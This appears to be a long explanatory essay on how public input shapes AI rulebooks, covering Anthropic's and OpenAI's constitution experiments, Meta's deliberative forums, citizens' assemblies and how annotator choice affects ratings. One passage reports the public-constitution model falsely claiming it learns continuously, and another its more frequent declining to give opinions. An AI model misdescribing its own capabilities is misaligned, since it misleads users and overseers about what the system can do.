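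Huang and colleagues concluded that participants mostly agreed on how a chatbot should behave. They measured polarisation as 1 minus the gap between the share who agree with a statement and the share who disagree, so an even split scores 1. The median was 0.25, the score a statement gets if 80% agree, 5% disagree and the rest pass. The agreement is real, but much of it is about statements such as "AI should be respectful", which few people would oppose. Participants saw no examples of a model's behaviour and, unlike members of citizens' forums, could not discuss the statements with one another. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people who accept the same principle may want different things from it in practice.

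### From votes to a trained model

Three members of the team separately merged overlapping statements, then settled their differences. They reworded each result as an instruction for choosing between two answers, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The public constitution had 75 principles and the standard one had 58, with about half the concepts overlapping. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour rather than bad. Some of its principles were odd, including one that preferred the answer with "the least jealousy towards humans".

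All the principles counted equally, although participants surely cared more about some than others. Nobody decided which principle should take priority when two conflict.

The researchers then trained one model on each constitution using constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against the written principles. They used the same data, number of training steps and random seeds for both models, so the only planned difference was the constitution.

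| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU), correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

The two models were equally able. The Elo scores, which use a scale from chess, come from paid raters who talked to two models at once and chose the better answer, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. A lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of the time. The standard model had that lead on harmlessness, and Huang and colleagues call the difference only just statistically significant. (Their table labels the row "harmfulness", but their text treats a higher score as better.)

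The bias test, BBQ, contains questions that the given facts can't answer. In an invented example, a blind man and a sighted man apply for a job, and the question is which of them was unqualified. The right answer is that there isn't enough information, and a model that names the blind man shows bias. The public model had a lower bias score than the standard one in all nine categories, and than Claude Instant 1.2, a model Anthropic already sold, in six. The paper plots these scores as bars without giving figures, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

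Huang and colleagues also compared the models' answers to opinion-poll questions with those of Americans ranging from very conservative to very liberal. The public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every group. They think this happened because the public model more often declined to give an opinion. The result fits participants' request for a balanced chatbot rather than one that shared their politics.

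The public model declined some questions, but it explained why the moon landings were real, while the standard model replied that it had no view on the matter. One principle that participants approved, favouring answers that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement", seems to have made another answer less accurate. When the researchers asked the public model whether it could learn new things, it replied that it was designed to learn continuously. The standard model replied, more accurately, that its knowledge came from its initial training and did not change with new experiences. The public constitution has several principles about truthfulness, but it doesn't rank them above the one about learning.

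### Did public input reduce the bias?

CIP called the exercise a success, citing the lower bias and equal performance on other tests. Because the researchers held everything else constant, the constitution is the most likely cause of the lower bias score, but they trained only one model on each text, so chance could have contributed. It is harder to tell whether the public's involvement mattered or only the constitution's wording.

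The two constitutions differ in length, tone, subject and style, and any of these could affect BBQ results. Caution alone would improve them, because the right answer is always that the facts don't settle the matter, and the public model was more likely to decline to answer on the poll questions. The rule against giving information without high confidence may have encouraged this caution, and it was a seed statement from the researchers.

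The evidence for the public's contribution is better on disability. Participants wrote three statements about people with disabilities, Anthropic's constitution had no comparable rule, and bias fell by a comparatively large amount in that category. Huang and colleagues suggest a connection but did not test it. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on how to write and evaluate constitutions, notes that nobody had yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle.

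Researchers could delete the disability principle from the public constitution, retrain the model and see whether bias against disabled people returns. They could also have Anthropic's staff write a new constitution of the same length and tone without seeing the public's. If the staff's model did equally well, better drafting alone could explain the original result. If it did worse because the staff had again forgotten disability, this would support the argument that outsiders notice what developers miss. Either way, BBQ measures answers to test questions, so a lower bias score doesn't show that disabled people get better help from a chatbot.

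### OpenAI infers rules from rankings

OpenAI's interest in public input also dates from 2023, when it offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams experimenting with democratic ways of setting rules for AI. By the time it released the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, it had been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and it said it wanted much broader public input in future.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports the result of a larger effort to connect such input to the rulebook. About 1,000 people took part, living in 19 countries and originally from more than 50. The sample was diverse but not representative. About a third of participants lived in the US, and all had to be able to read English.

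Participants each saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, with four possible answers to each. Without reading the Model Spec, they ranked the answers, explained their choices and rated criteria for a good answer. OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Four answers make six pairs, so if agreement is counted pair by pair, a typical participant and the model put about five of the six in the same order, compared with three on average for random ordering.

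Asking people about actual answers avoids a weakness of the Polis exercise, in which they voted on abstract principles, but it makes the 80% agreement difficult to interpret. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that earlier training rather than from the Spec. OpenAI could check this by having the same model rank the answers without the Spec. If agreement stayed near 80%, the figure would be weak evidence that people endorse the document.

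Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Most of the differences were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI chose the prompts, and a selection with more political questions would probably have lowered the average agreement.

OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposals. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the manual method, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed, such as the value people placed on recognising indirect signs of suicidal intent, but a researcher could not read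 all the comments if a million people took part.

### What OpenAI adopted, deferred and refused

OpenAI's staff used the company's normal internal review to decide what to do with the proposals. They weighed participants' preferences against planned product changes, safety policy and risks that the study could not detect. They were also less willing to change rules that users and developers cannot override, which are near the top of the Spec's hierarchy.

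OwnYourAI, an AI vendor, quotes one change that OpenAI adopted, and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarises two changes that OpenAI did not adopt.

| Proposal | Outcome | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever its topic and whichever politician or party it concerns | Adopted | The existing ban on exploiting the characteristics of a person or group for manipulation stayed in place |
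| Allow political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused | Risk of political targeting |
| Allow erotica for adults | Deferred | OpenAI wanted more research and product work first |

OwnYourAI describes both unsuccessful proposals as deferred, so not everyone who read the announcement could tell whether they had been refused or delayed.

The adopted change is modest. The old text already allowed general persuasive political content on the same condition, and the new text makes clear that this covers named politicians, parties and campaigns. OpenAI distinguished such clarifications of what the Spec already meant from changes of principle. It rejected the proposal to allow tailored political content, which would have changed a principle.

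OpenAI had a reasonable argument for overruling participants. A participant who likes a leaflet written for retired nurses is judging that one leaflet, and the study never asked her to consider what would happen if a campaign sent a different message to every voter in the country. OpenAI makes the same point about erotica, which participants judged without weighing children's safety. But leaving such considerations out of a study makes it easy for the company to overrule whatever the study finds. Participants would have had more influence if OpenAI had explained the risks and asked them again.

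OpenAI did not check the final proposals with participants, and it says its interpretation may not match what they meant. This counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder. Going back to participants would have been practical, since 685 of them returned to rank more answers in a later study.

### Asking for reasons as well as rankings

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes that later study, which looked for the reasons behind people's preferences, which ordinary preference data leave out. The original participants had also written and rated criteria for each prompt, on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). After cleaning, about 15,000 criteria remained for 986 prompts.

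The criteria often conflict. For a prompt about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, one criterion is that the response should give arguments on both sides, and another is that it should take a clear, one-sided stance. Hitzig and colleagues therefore released a full version that includes the contradictions and a shorter one that keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria for each prompt. For the basic income prompt, the shorter version keeps the criterion about giving both sides and drops the other. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants.

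Averaging protects minorities less than group-aware consensus does. If nine people rate a criterion +9 and one person rates it −9, the average is +7.2, so the criterion still counts strongly in favour of an answer. In the full version, Hitzig and colleagues multiply this average by the fourth root of the number of people who rated the criterion, so a criterion that 16 people rated counts twice as much as one with the same average that only one person rated. A criterion that a participant wrote has only its author's rating, so its multiplier is 1.

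To test the scores, the researchers asked 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The scores were better at predicting the crowd's combined ranking, putting about 75% of pairs in the right order. This difference is expected when people disagree, since no single score can match them all. CoVal shows those disagreements, but it doesn't give participants any authority over the Model Spec. Hitzig and colleagues state that the criteria represent participants' views and refer readers to the Spec for OpenAI's views.

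### Who writes the rulebooks now

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a process in which any employee can comment or propose a change. Dozens have contributed text, and a group drawn from different departments approves the final version. Many changes since 2024 came from public feedback, according to OpenAI, including comment forms, published criticism and efforts to gather democratic input, but employees decide which suggestions to use.

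Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that in the October 2026 version, OpenAI still writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users give instructions. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says OpenAI rewrote the Spec because more capable models need to understand human intentions and values in situations that their instructions do not cover.

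Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions of the Spec and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the same absolute prohibitions and essentially the same chain of command. It is therefore plausible, but not certain, that the 2025 clarification on political content survives in some form. He also found many line edits, and a clarification of one or two sentences could easily be removed. OpenAI also cut whole sections that told the model to love humanity and be curious, and wording that came from participants has no more protection than those sections had. A public ledger of the kind Mushkani proposes would let participants see whether their wording had lasted.

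Anthropic's public constitution was an experiment, and the company did not adopt it as a whole. It did adopt one principle from the research, on respect for disability rights, and reported the addition in its 2024 model card for Claude 3. This is a documented change to a commercial product, on the subject where the public had most clearly added something that staff had left out.

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its old list of principles with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). The document names Anthropic staff and several Claude models among the contributors and thanks colleagues and external reviewers for feedback, but does not credit a public vote or survey. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, counted fifteen named outside reviewers, two of them Catholic clergy. These reviewers may well have improved the text, but Anthropic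 consulted them as individuals with relevant knowledge, not as representatives of the public. According to a commentary on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, the document's importance will depend partly on which outsiders may help shape it.

The new format would also make the 2023 method harder to repeat. The old constitution was a list of separate instructions, so participants could accept or reject each one and add their own. The 2026 constitution is more than 35,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) of connected prose, which explains how Claude should think as well as what it should do. People could still vote on particular cases or debate a chapter, but if they voted on single sentences, they would miss most of the surrounding reasoning.

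## Do citizens' forums on AI change what companies and governments do?

Deliberative forums give people information, time and a chance to debate with others before they answer, whereas people who vote on a chatbot's rules one at a time have little chance to ask questions or hear objections. Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, has sponsored several deliberative forums since 2022. There is reasonable evidence that these forums change some participants' opinions, but much less evidence that they change products.

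### How a forum works

In the classic design, organisers invite people at random, then draw lots among those who accept to get a representative sample. Members read a briefing with arguments for and against each option, discuss it in small moderated groups, and question experts who disagree. In a citizens' assembly, members finish by writing recommendations, often after several weekends. In a Deliberative Poll, the method of Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, members answer the same questionnaire at the start and the end.

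Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that ordinary polls give only broad indications of how the public may judge different proposals. If the invented city asked residents whether software should look for benefit fraud, many would say yes without knowing that a high score delays a family's payment. Forum members would learn this first, and could ask how many honest claims the software flags. Their final answers are an estimate of what all residents would think if they had the same information and time to discuss it. A politician facing an election usually wants to know what residents think now, which may be different.

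Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe how Meta and Stanford ran a forum on chatbots in October 2023.

1. The polling company YouGov interviewed about 16,300 members of its online panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, countries that Meta had picked. Of these, 5,476 were interested in taking part.
2. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and put the other 1,502 in a control group, whose members would only answer the two surveys.
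3. An advisory committee checked the briefing, which gave the pros and cons of 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave.
4. Over a weekend, 1,545 people met in small groups by video. Software managed the queue of speakers, encouraged quiet members and stepped in when somebody was uncivil.
5. The groups wrote questions for panels of experts, heard the answers, and completed the survey again.

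YouGov's panels consist of people who signed up to answer surveys, so the participants were not a random sample of the whole population. Nearly 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, about the same as the share of all Americans who had heard of ChatGPT that March. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by traits such as age, gender and education, and say the results apply to each country's population. But that weighting may not correct for participants' greater familiarity with chatbots.

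### What the discussions changed

The control group matters because opinions about AI were changing anyway in late 2023. Chang and colleagues estimated the effect of taking part as

(participants' score after − before) − (control group's score after − before)

One proposal would let chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them. Among Americans, its average score fell by 0.97 points in the forum and by about 0.37 in the control group, so taking part accounts for about 0.6 points of the drop. The share of participants who opposed the proposal rose from 36% to 52%.

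Chang and colleagues made this comparison for 36 measures in each country. The change was statistically significant on 11 measures in Spain, 8 in Germany, 7 in Brazil and 4 in the US. Chance would produce about two per country at the usual 5% threshold, so the evidence that discussion changed minds is fairly strong in Spain and weak in the US. The most consistent results concerned memory. Support for using past conversations secretly fell in three of the four countries. Support for using them if people know about it and can see and delete their history rose in three.

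The two groups weren't fully comparable, however. Only 39% of the people invited to the forum took part, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey. The participants were therefore probably keener, and might have read more about chatbots that month and changed their minds even without a forum. In Germany, the groups differed significantly on 13 of the 36 measures before the discussions began.

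The share of participants who knew that a chatbot is "hallucinating" when it makes up false information rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in Germany, Spain and the US, and by 7 points in Brazil.

People often worry that the experts who write a forum's briefing can steer the result. Participants in all four countries left with a more positive view of AI's impact, by 4 to 9 points, which would suit a sponsor that sells AI. But the share of American participants who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data also rose, from 57% to 69%, which suggests that the forum informed people more than it promoted AI. The organisers could test this further by giving half the groups a briefing written by the company's critics and comparing the two halves' conclusions.

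Opinions that discussion doesn't change are also informative. After the forum, more than 70% of participants in every country wanted chatbots limited to friendly companionship, without romantic relationships. At least two-thirds had thought so beforehand.

### What Meta did with the answers

Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* says the forum influenced the company's notifications to users about AI and their data, its approach to chatbot memory, and its move to a more neutral default style for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user). None of these changes deals with romantic relationships.

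On memory, Meta cites an overwhelming consensus that chatbots should use past conversations as long as people know they do. Between 74% and 84% of participants favoured this after the forum, but 67% to 78% had favoured it before, so Meta would have learned much the same from an ordinary survey. The version that also lets people see and delete their history had more support, 78% to 88%, and discussion had a clearer effect on that support. Meta doesn't mention that condition in its example.

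The most specific claim about a product concerns an earlier forum, in which Meta consulted 6,488 people in 32 countries in December 2022 about its responsibility for bullying in virtual reality. Meta says the forum played a direct role in its decision to offer people who build public virtual worlds "mute assist", which automatically detects speech in those worlds. The evidence that the forum led to this feature is Meta's own statement. To check it, an outsider would need internal records showing what the product team had planned before the forum and why it changed course.

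Such links are hard to trace partly because Meta prefers questions that affect a whole area of policy to questions about a single product. Meta also says it can keep returning to the 2023 answers as new decisions come up, so it matters whether participants' opinions last. Chang and colleagues report one survey after the event. About 40% of participants had never used a chatbot before the event, and they may think differently after two years of using one. If Meta wants to rely on the answers for that long, it should ask participants again.

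The sponsor also decides what people may discuss. In October 2024, Meta asked 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey how AI agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences". The question assumes that agents should provide them. Participants supported agents that remember conversations and adapt to local culture, provided users have control. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* presents this as public support for its vision of personalised AI. Meta can also choose broader questions, as it did at a forum in November 2025, when it asked 550 people in India and the US who should decide the rules for wearable devices.

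Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab announced in *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* that Meta would publish more about how it uses the results, and that the lab would hold calls to tell past participants about Meta's response. Meta's page on the 2024 forum, updated in March 2026, lists findings but no product changes. An observer who saw Meta's process from the inside, and whose account appears in The Living Library, was excited by it as a proof of concept but thought it would need to be more open and give participants more power before anyone could call it democratic.

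### Forums with other sponsors

In November 2025, Meta joined Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal in a forum on AI agents, with 503 people from India and the US. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants were happy to give agents low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to these if the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing them.

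Outside groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the forum's briefing. Involving six companies makes it harder for any one of them to shape the agenda, but it also spreads the responsibility for acting on the results. Cohere's chief AI officer said that participants' views underscored the importance of the company's existing focus on security, privacy and safeguards, but that statement doesn't describe a change. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* doesn't name a changed product either. Before the forum, an organiser wrote in Tech Policy Press that it should help companies build trust and legitimacy with users, though companies could gain that trust just by holding it.

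The Collective Intelligence Project, which helped Anthropic collect public rules in 2023, runs online consultations called Global Dialogues. Each usually involves about 1,000 people in dozens of countries, who answer questions and vote on one another's answers. The consultations are quicker and reach more countries than a Deliberative Poll, but participants don't spend a weekend in discussion, and their opinions aren't measured before and after, so there is no change to compare with a control group. *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes a round on trust in agents that the project developed with the six-company forum. The round aimed to bring public views into decisions about agents, but that doesn't show that a company decided differently.

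The same gap exists in CIP's earlier work with OpenAI. In June 2023, they asked Americans which AI risks worried them most. In *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, Andresen (2023) described a plan for the resulting list to inform OpenAI's model tests and release criteria.

| Forum | Participants | Control group | Change the sponsor credits to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullying in virtual reality, 2022 | 6,488 in 32 countries | Not mentioned in Meta's summary | Mute assist |
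| Chatbots, 2023 | 1,545 in 4 countries | Yes, 1,108 people | Notifications, approach to memory, neutral default |
| Personalised agents, 2024 | 887 in 5 countries | Not mentioned in the summaries | No product named |
| Agents, six companies, 2025 | 503 in 2 countries | Not mentioned in the summaries | No product named |
| Global Dialogues | About 1,000 a round | No | No product named in the post on agents |

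Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* includes a Deliberative Poll in Taiwan on using AI to improve information integrity. Taiwan's digital ministry, then led by Audrey Tang, held it in March 2024 with about 450 people. Later that year Taiwan passed an anti-fraud law that requires online platforms to verify who pays for advertisements, and Tang has credited the poll with helping to bring it about. This is a more substantial result than any of Meta's. But scam advertisements with faked celebrity endorsements were already a well-known problem in Taiwan, so the government might have passed a similar law anyway. A control group could show that discussion changed opinions, but not that those opinions changed the law.

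Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab also polled Americans in October 2025 on the proposals in Colorado's AI act, which covers algorithms that make decisions about people, like the invented city's fraud score. The poll, described in *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, involved 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado, and had control groups.

### When a sponsor has to answer

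Citizens' assemblies on other subjects have had more influence, especially when someone had committed to a next step. In Ireland, 99 citizens chosen largely at random recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion. Their recommendation led parliament to call a referendum, and in 2018 about 66% of voters supported repeal. But in 2024 voters heavily rejected two amendments on family and care that had grown out of a later assembly, although the government had changed the assembly's wording.

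A promise to a citizens' forum may have little effect on what a government does, as in France. President Macron told the 150 members of the Citizens' Convention on Climate that he would pass on their proposals "without filter". The government then dropped or weakened many of the 149 proposals, and when the members met again in 2021, they gave its response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. They could complain publicly because their proposals and Macron's promise were public. Participants in a company forum are in a weaker position because the company has usually promised only to consider their views.

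In Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium, a permanent council of citizens chosen by lot picks the subjects for citizens' assemblies. The rules require the regional parliament to debate the assemblies' recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* notes that the region has become a testing ground for such methods. This arrangement addresses two of the main objections to company forums, because citizens choose the questions and politicians must respond to the answers. An AI company could copy it by letting past participants set the next forum's agenda and publishing a reply to each proposal.

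A permanent council also partly addresses a concern raised in an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which argues that research on AI and democracy should pay more attention to lasting publics than to assemblies that meet briefly. Few members of a forum will check whether the company has acted once the forum ends, while a claimants' association can raise the same complaint with the city every month until it gets an answer.

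### Landemore's global assembly

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, co-wrote a call for global citizen deliberation on AI in 2023. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said development of the most powerful models should slow down. Landemore and Tang (2026) argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that a citizens' assembly could help the two leaders slow it down.

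The argument depends on what kind of game the companies are playing. Landemore and Tang compare it to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Suppose that racing ahead is worth 3 to a company whatever its rival does, and that slowing down is worth 4 if the rival also slows down and 0 if it doesn't. If the company thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down has an expected value of 4*p*, which is more than 3 only if *p* is above 75%. Companies in this position need assurance more than coercion. But if racing against a rival that has slowed down is worth 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and a company does better by racing even if it is certain that its rival will slow down.

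Landemore and Tang believe that companies and governments are in a stag hunt, because if racing could ruin everyone, a shared slowdown is worth more to each of them than a temporary lead. A government that expects the first country with superintelligence to gain a lasting military advantage would disagree. The proposal therefore depends on persuading leaders that racing is dangerous and that the others would slow down too.

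Assurance requires someone to verify what each company is doing and a witness all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have. But the companies bring in these evaluators and define the risk thresholds, so Landemore and Tang doubt that rivals will trust the results. They want an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and national governments.

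Such an assembly could be a more credible judge of how much risk is acceptable, which isn't a purely technical question. It would still depend on experts to find out what was happening inside a data centre, and it would need American and Chinese members whom both governments accept as independent. Neither the governments nor the companies would have to listen to it. Austin (2026) complains in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that the companies' voluntary White House accord of September 2026 came without a public vote.

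Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, from a month before her essay with Tang, sets out a three-stage plan for a global AI constitution. First, companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should be for and what it should never do, and produce a draft within months. Next, people from around the world would discuss the draft with one another online. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, change or replace it. She suggests that the UN should convene this assembly so that the companies don't control the process.

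The first stage is feasible. In 2025 Anthropic had an AI interviewer question nearly 81,000 of its users in 159 countries within a week. But Landemore concedes that chatbot users may not represent humanity, and that the models summarising their answers tend to compress humanity's moral diversity. Companies would also control the software that reports what the public wants from them. Landemore proposes using several models, whose disagreements would be recorded, and letting people correct the draft in the later stages. But if the money or political interest ran out after the first stage, the companies' draft would be the only one.

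Landemore doesn't expect the constitution to be enforceable. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which many signatories violate but which campaigners and governments still cite. She also wants countries and companies that refuse to take part to lose access to joint safety research and favourable terms for chips. These penalties could give the constitution some force, but only if the governments and companies that control the chips agreed to withhold them.

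### A Citizens' Track at the UN

The Citizens' Track on AI has the more modest aim of connecting public deliberation to meetings that governments already hold. It is a civil-society campaign, not a UN body. Connected by Data, a British group, is its interim secretariat, and its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly. It targets the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the AI summit in Geneva in 2027. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue, and by September it was holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

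*A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, the Social Science Research Council's summary of the campaign's report, proposes that the officials who run such meetings create "docking points" where they would consider and engage with evidence from public deliberations. Funders would pay for local assemblies and for the organisations that connect them to global meetings. Local groups would run many of these assemblies, so AI companies would have less control over the questions than they do in their own forums.

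The summary also says that participation cuts through geopolitical and corporate gridlock, but forums on AI have yet to show this. A duty to hear and consider evidence would only be consultation on Arnstein's ladder. The campaign could ask governments to publish a reply to each recommendation by a fixed date, as Ostbelgien's parliament does for its citizens. Governments might well accept this because they could still reject recommendations, though they would have to give their reasons in public.

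## Does it matter who rates a model's answers?

Members of a citizens' forum tell a company what they think, and the company decides whether to act on it. Annotators who rate a chatbot's answers affect the product more directly, because developers train the model on their ratings. The choice of annotators matters only if different people rate the same answers differently and training preserves that difference in the finished model. There is fairly good evidence that groups rate differently, but standard training methods discard much of the difference.

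### How far ratings differ between groups

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 people born in 75 countries to hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants chose what to talk about, but the researchers asked them to have some conversations about their own values and some about subjects that divide their community. Up to four models answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

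Kirk and colleagues used the ratings to rank 21 models, then recalculated the ranking for different groups. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when only US participants were included. Llama 7B fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. These are large changes, but they don't all reflect differences in taste. Older participants asked more about elections and travel, for example, so a model that was bad at those subjects would rank lower among them even if people of all ages agreed about each answer. Chance also affected the rankings, since random samples of 100 people were too noisy to separate the top ten models clearly.

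The researchers also tested what would happen if a small panel chose one model for everybody. They drew panels of 10 to 100 people from a US sample matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity, identified each panel's favourite model, and checked how other participants had rated it. Larger panels generally chose better. Panels drawn from only one group, such as men, tended to choose worse for people outside it. Panels of 100 white participants chose better for the US sample as a whole than mixed panels of the same size, but worse for non-white participants. Even the most popular model was a US participant's first choice only 45% of the time, compared with 25% if people had picked at random from four answers, so no panel could have found one model that most people would choose.

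Safety ratings raise a different problem, because developers usually reduce them to a single verdict of safe or unsafe. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) covers 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an unsafe reply. The researchers recruited 123 US raters of various ages and racial groups, and kept the ratings of the 104 who had worked carefully. Each rated every conversation for harm, bias, misinformation and similar faults.

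Most annotation projects use only three to five raters per conversation. If 40% of the public would call a reply unsafe, a majority of three randomly chosen raters would call it unsafe about 35% of the time, so the label would depend heavily on which raters were chosen. With 104 raters, a majority would call it unsafe less than 2% of the time.

Aroyo and colleagues found that White raters were the most likely to share their group's most popular answer, and multiracial raters the least likely. A few multiracial raters are therefore a poor guide to other multiracial raters, though the finding doesn't show that one group is stricter than another. Each racial group had only 13 to 25 people, and if 22 raters split evenly on a conversation, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points.

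The clearest comparison between affected people and outsiders is *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), which collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, Black people, women and LGBTQ+ people. Three members of the group discussed in each post and three outsiders rated how toxic the post would be to that group. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Usually the outsiders saw harm that members didn't, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. In posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw. A moderation system trained on outsiders' ratings could therefore delete harmless posts about one group and leave up harmful posts about another.

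Some of the 27.5% would have occurred even if the groups did not differ. If 20% of all people would call a post toxic, two randomly chosen trios, each voting by majority, would disagree about it 19% of the time. Suvarna and colleagues did find statistically significant differences between members' and outsiders' ratings, so chance doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Having a second trio of members rate each post would have shown how much chance does explain.

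They then trained the same small Llama model on three sets of labels and tested it on 669 posts, counting the members' verdict as correct.

| Labels used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 64.3% |
| Outsiders' | 72.3% |
| Majority of members and outsiders together | 74.9% |
| Members' | 75.2% |

Members' labels scored 2.9 percentage points higher than outsiders', a difference of about 19 posts. They scored higher than the mixed labels by only about 2 posts, which is too small a difference to be meaningful. The test favoured members' labels because members decided the correct answers. Who labelled the posts mattered in this experiment, but much less than having people label them at all. The study used posts whose text came mostly from language models, so its figures may not apply to ratings of a chatbot's answers.

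### Why a person's group is a poor guide to their ratings

Groups can differ on average in what they prefer even when most of the variation is between individuals, so a developer that treats users according to their group's preferences may misjudge many of them. Interpretation of online hate "varies by country, but more by individual", according to the title of a 2018 study by Salminen and colleagues that Suvarna and colleagues cite.

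*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), by researchers mostly at Meta, is the largest test of this with chatbot answers. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for the study, 3,000 each in Brazil, France, India, Italy and the US. The samples were nationally representative on age, gender, education and region, and in the US also on race. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for a wedding toast or for help with public speaking, and chose among four answers to each.

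The researchers had selected three of the four answers to reflect different values. The fourth was the default reply of Meta's Llama 3.3. Most sets of answers used one of two contrasts from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One contrast is between traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, and "secular-rational" values, such as reason and individual choice. The other is between "survival" values, meaning economic and physical security, and "self-expression" values, which cover tolerance, autonomy and having a say.

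Preferences varied widely within each of the five countries, but the spread looked similar across them. For these requests, knowing whether a user lived in India or France would have helped a developer little in predicting which answer the user wanted.

This seems to conflict with a result from Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*. They trained a simple program to guess which of five countries people came from, based on their answers to a large survey of values. It was right 89% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. One reason for the apparent conflict is that surveys of values ask about topics like religion and bribery, which divide countries more than wedding toasts do.

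The other reason is that many weak differences add up to a strong one. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another would say yes to each of 41 unrelated questions. If you know only a person's country, you can predict her answer to any one question only 60% of the time. But if you know all 41 answers, you can guess her country about 90% of the time by checking whether most of them are yes. So a program can identify people's countries from their values even though country is a poor guide to any single rating.

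### How ratings enter training

Ratings usually influence a chatbot through a reward model. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the developer first combines the rankings of people who judged the same answers. The choice of annotators affects the rankings, but whether their disagreements are preserved depends on how the developer then processes those rankings.

The reward model's formula for the chance that answer A beats answer B, 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))), is called the Bradley–Terry model, after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Turned round, it gives the score gap that fits a given level of support *p*:

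score of A − score of B = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Suppose a developer's annotators are mostly young graduates, and 90% of them prefer answer A. The developer replaces them with a representative sample, and support for A falls to 70%.

| Annotators | Support for A | Score gap | Higher-scoring answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young graduates | 90% | 2.20 | A |
| Representative sample | 70% | 0.85 | A |
| A sample with the opposite majority | 45% | −0.20 | B |

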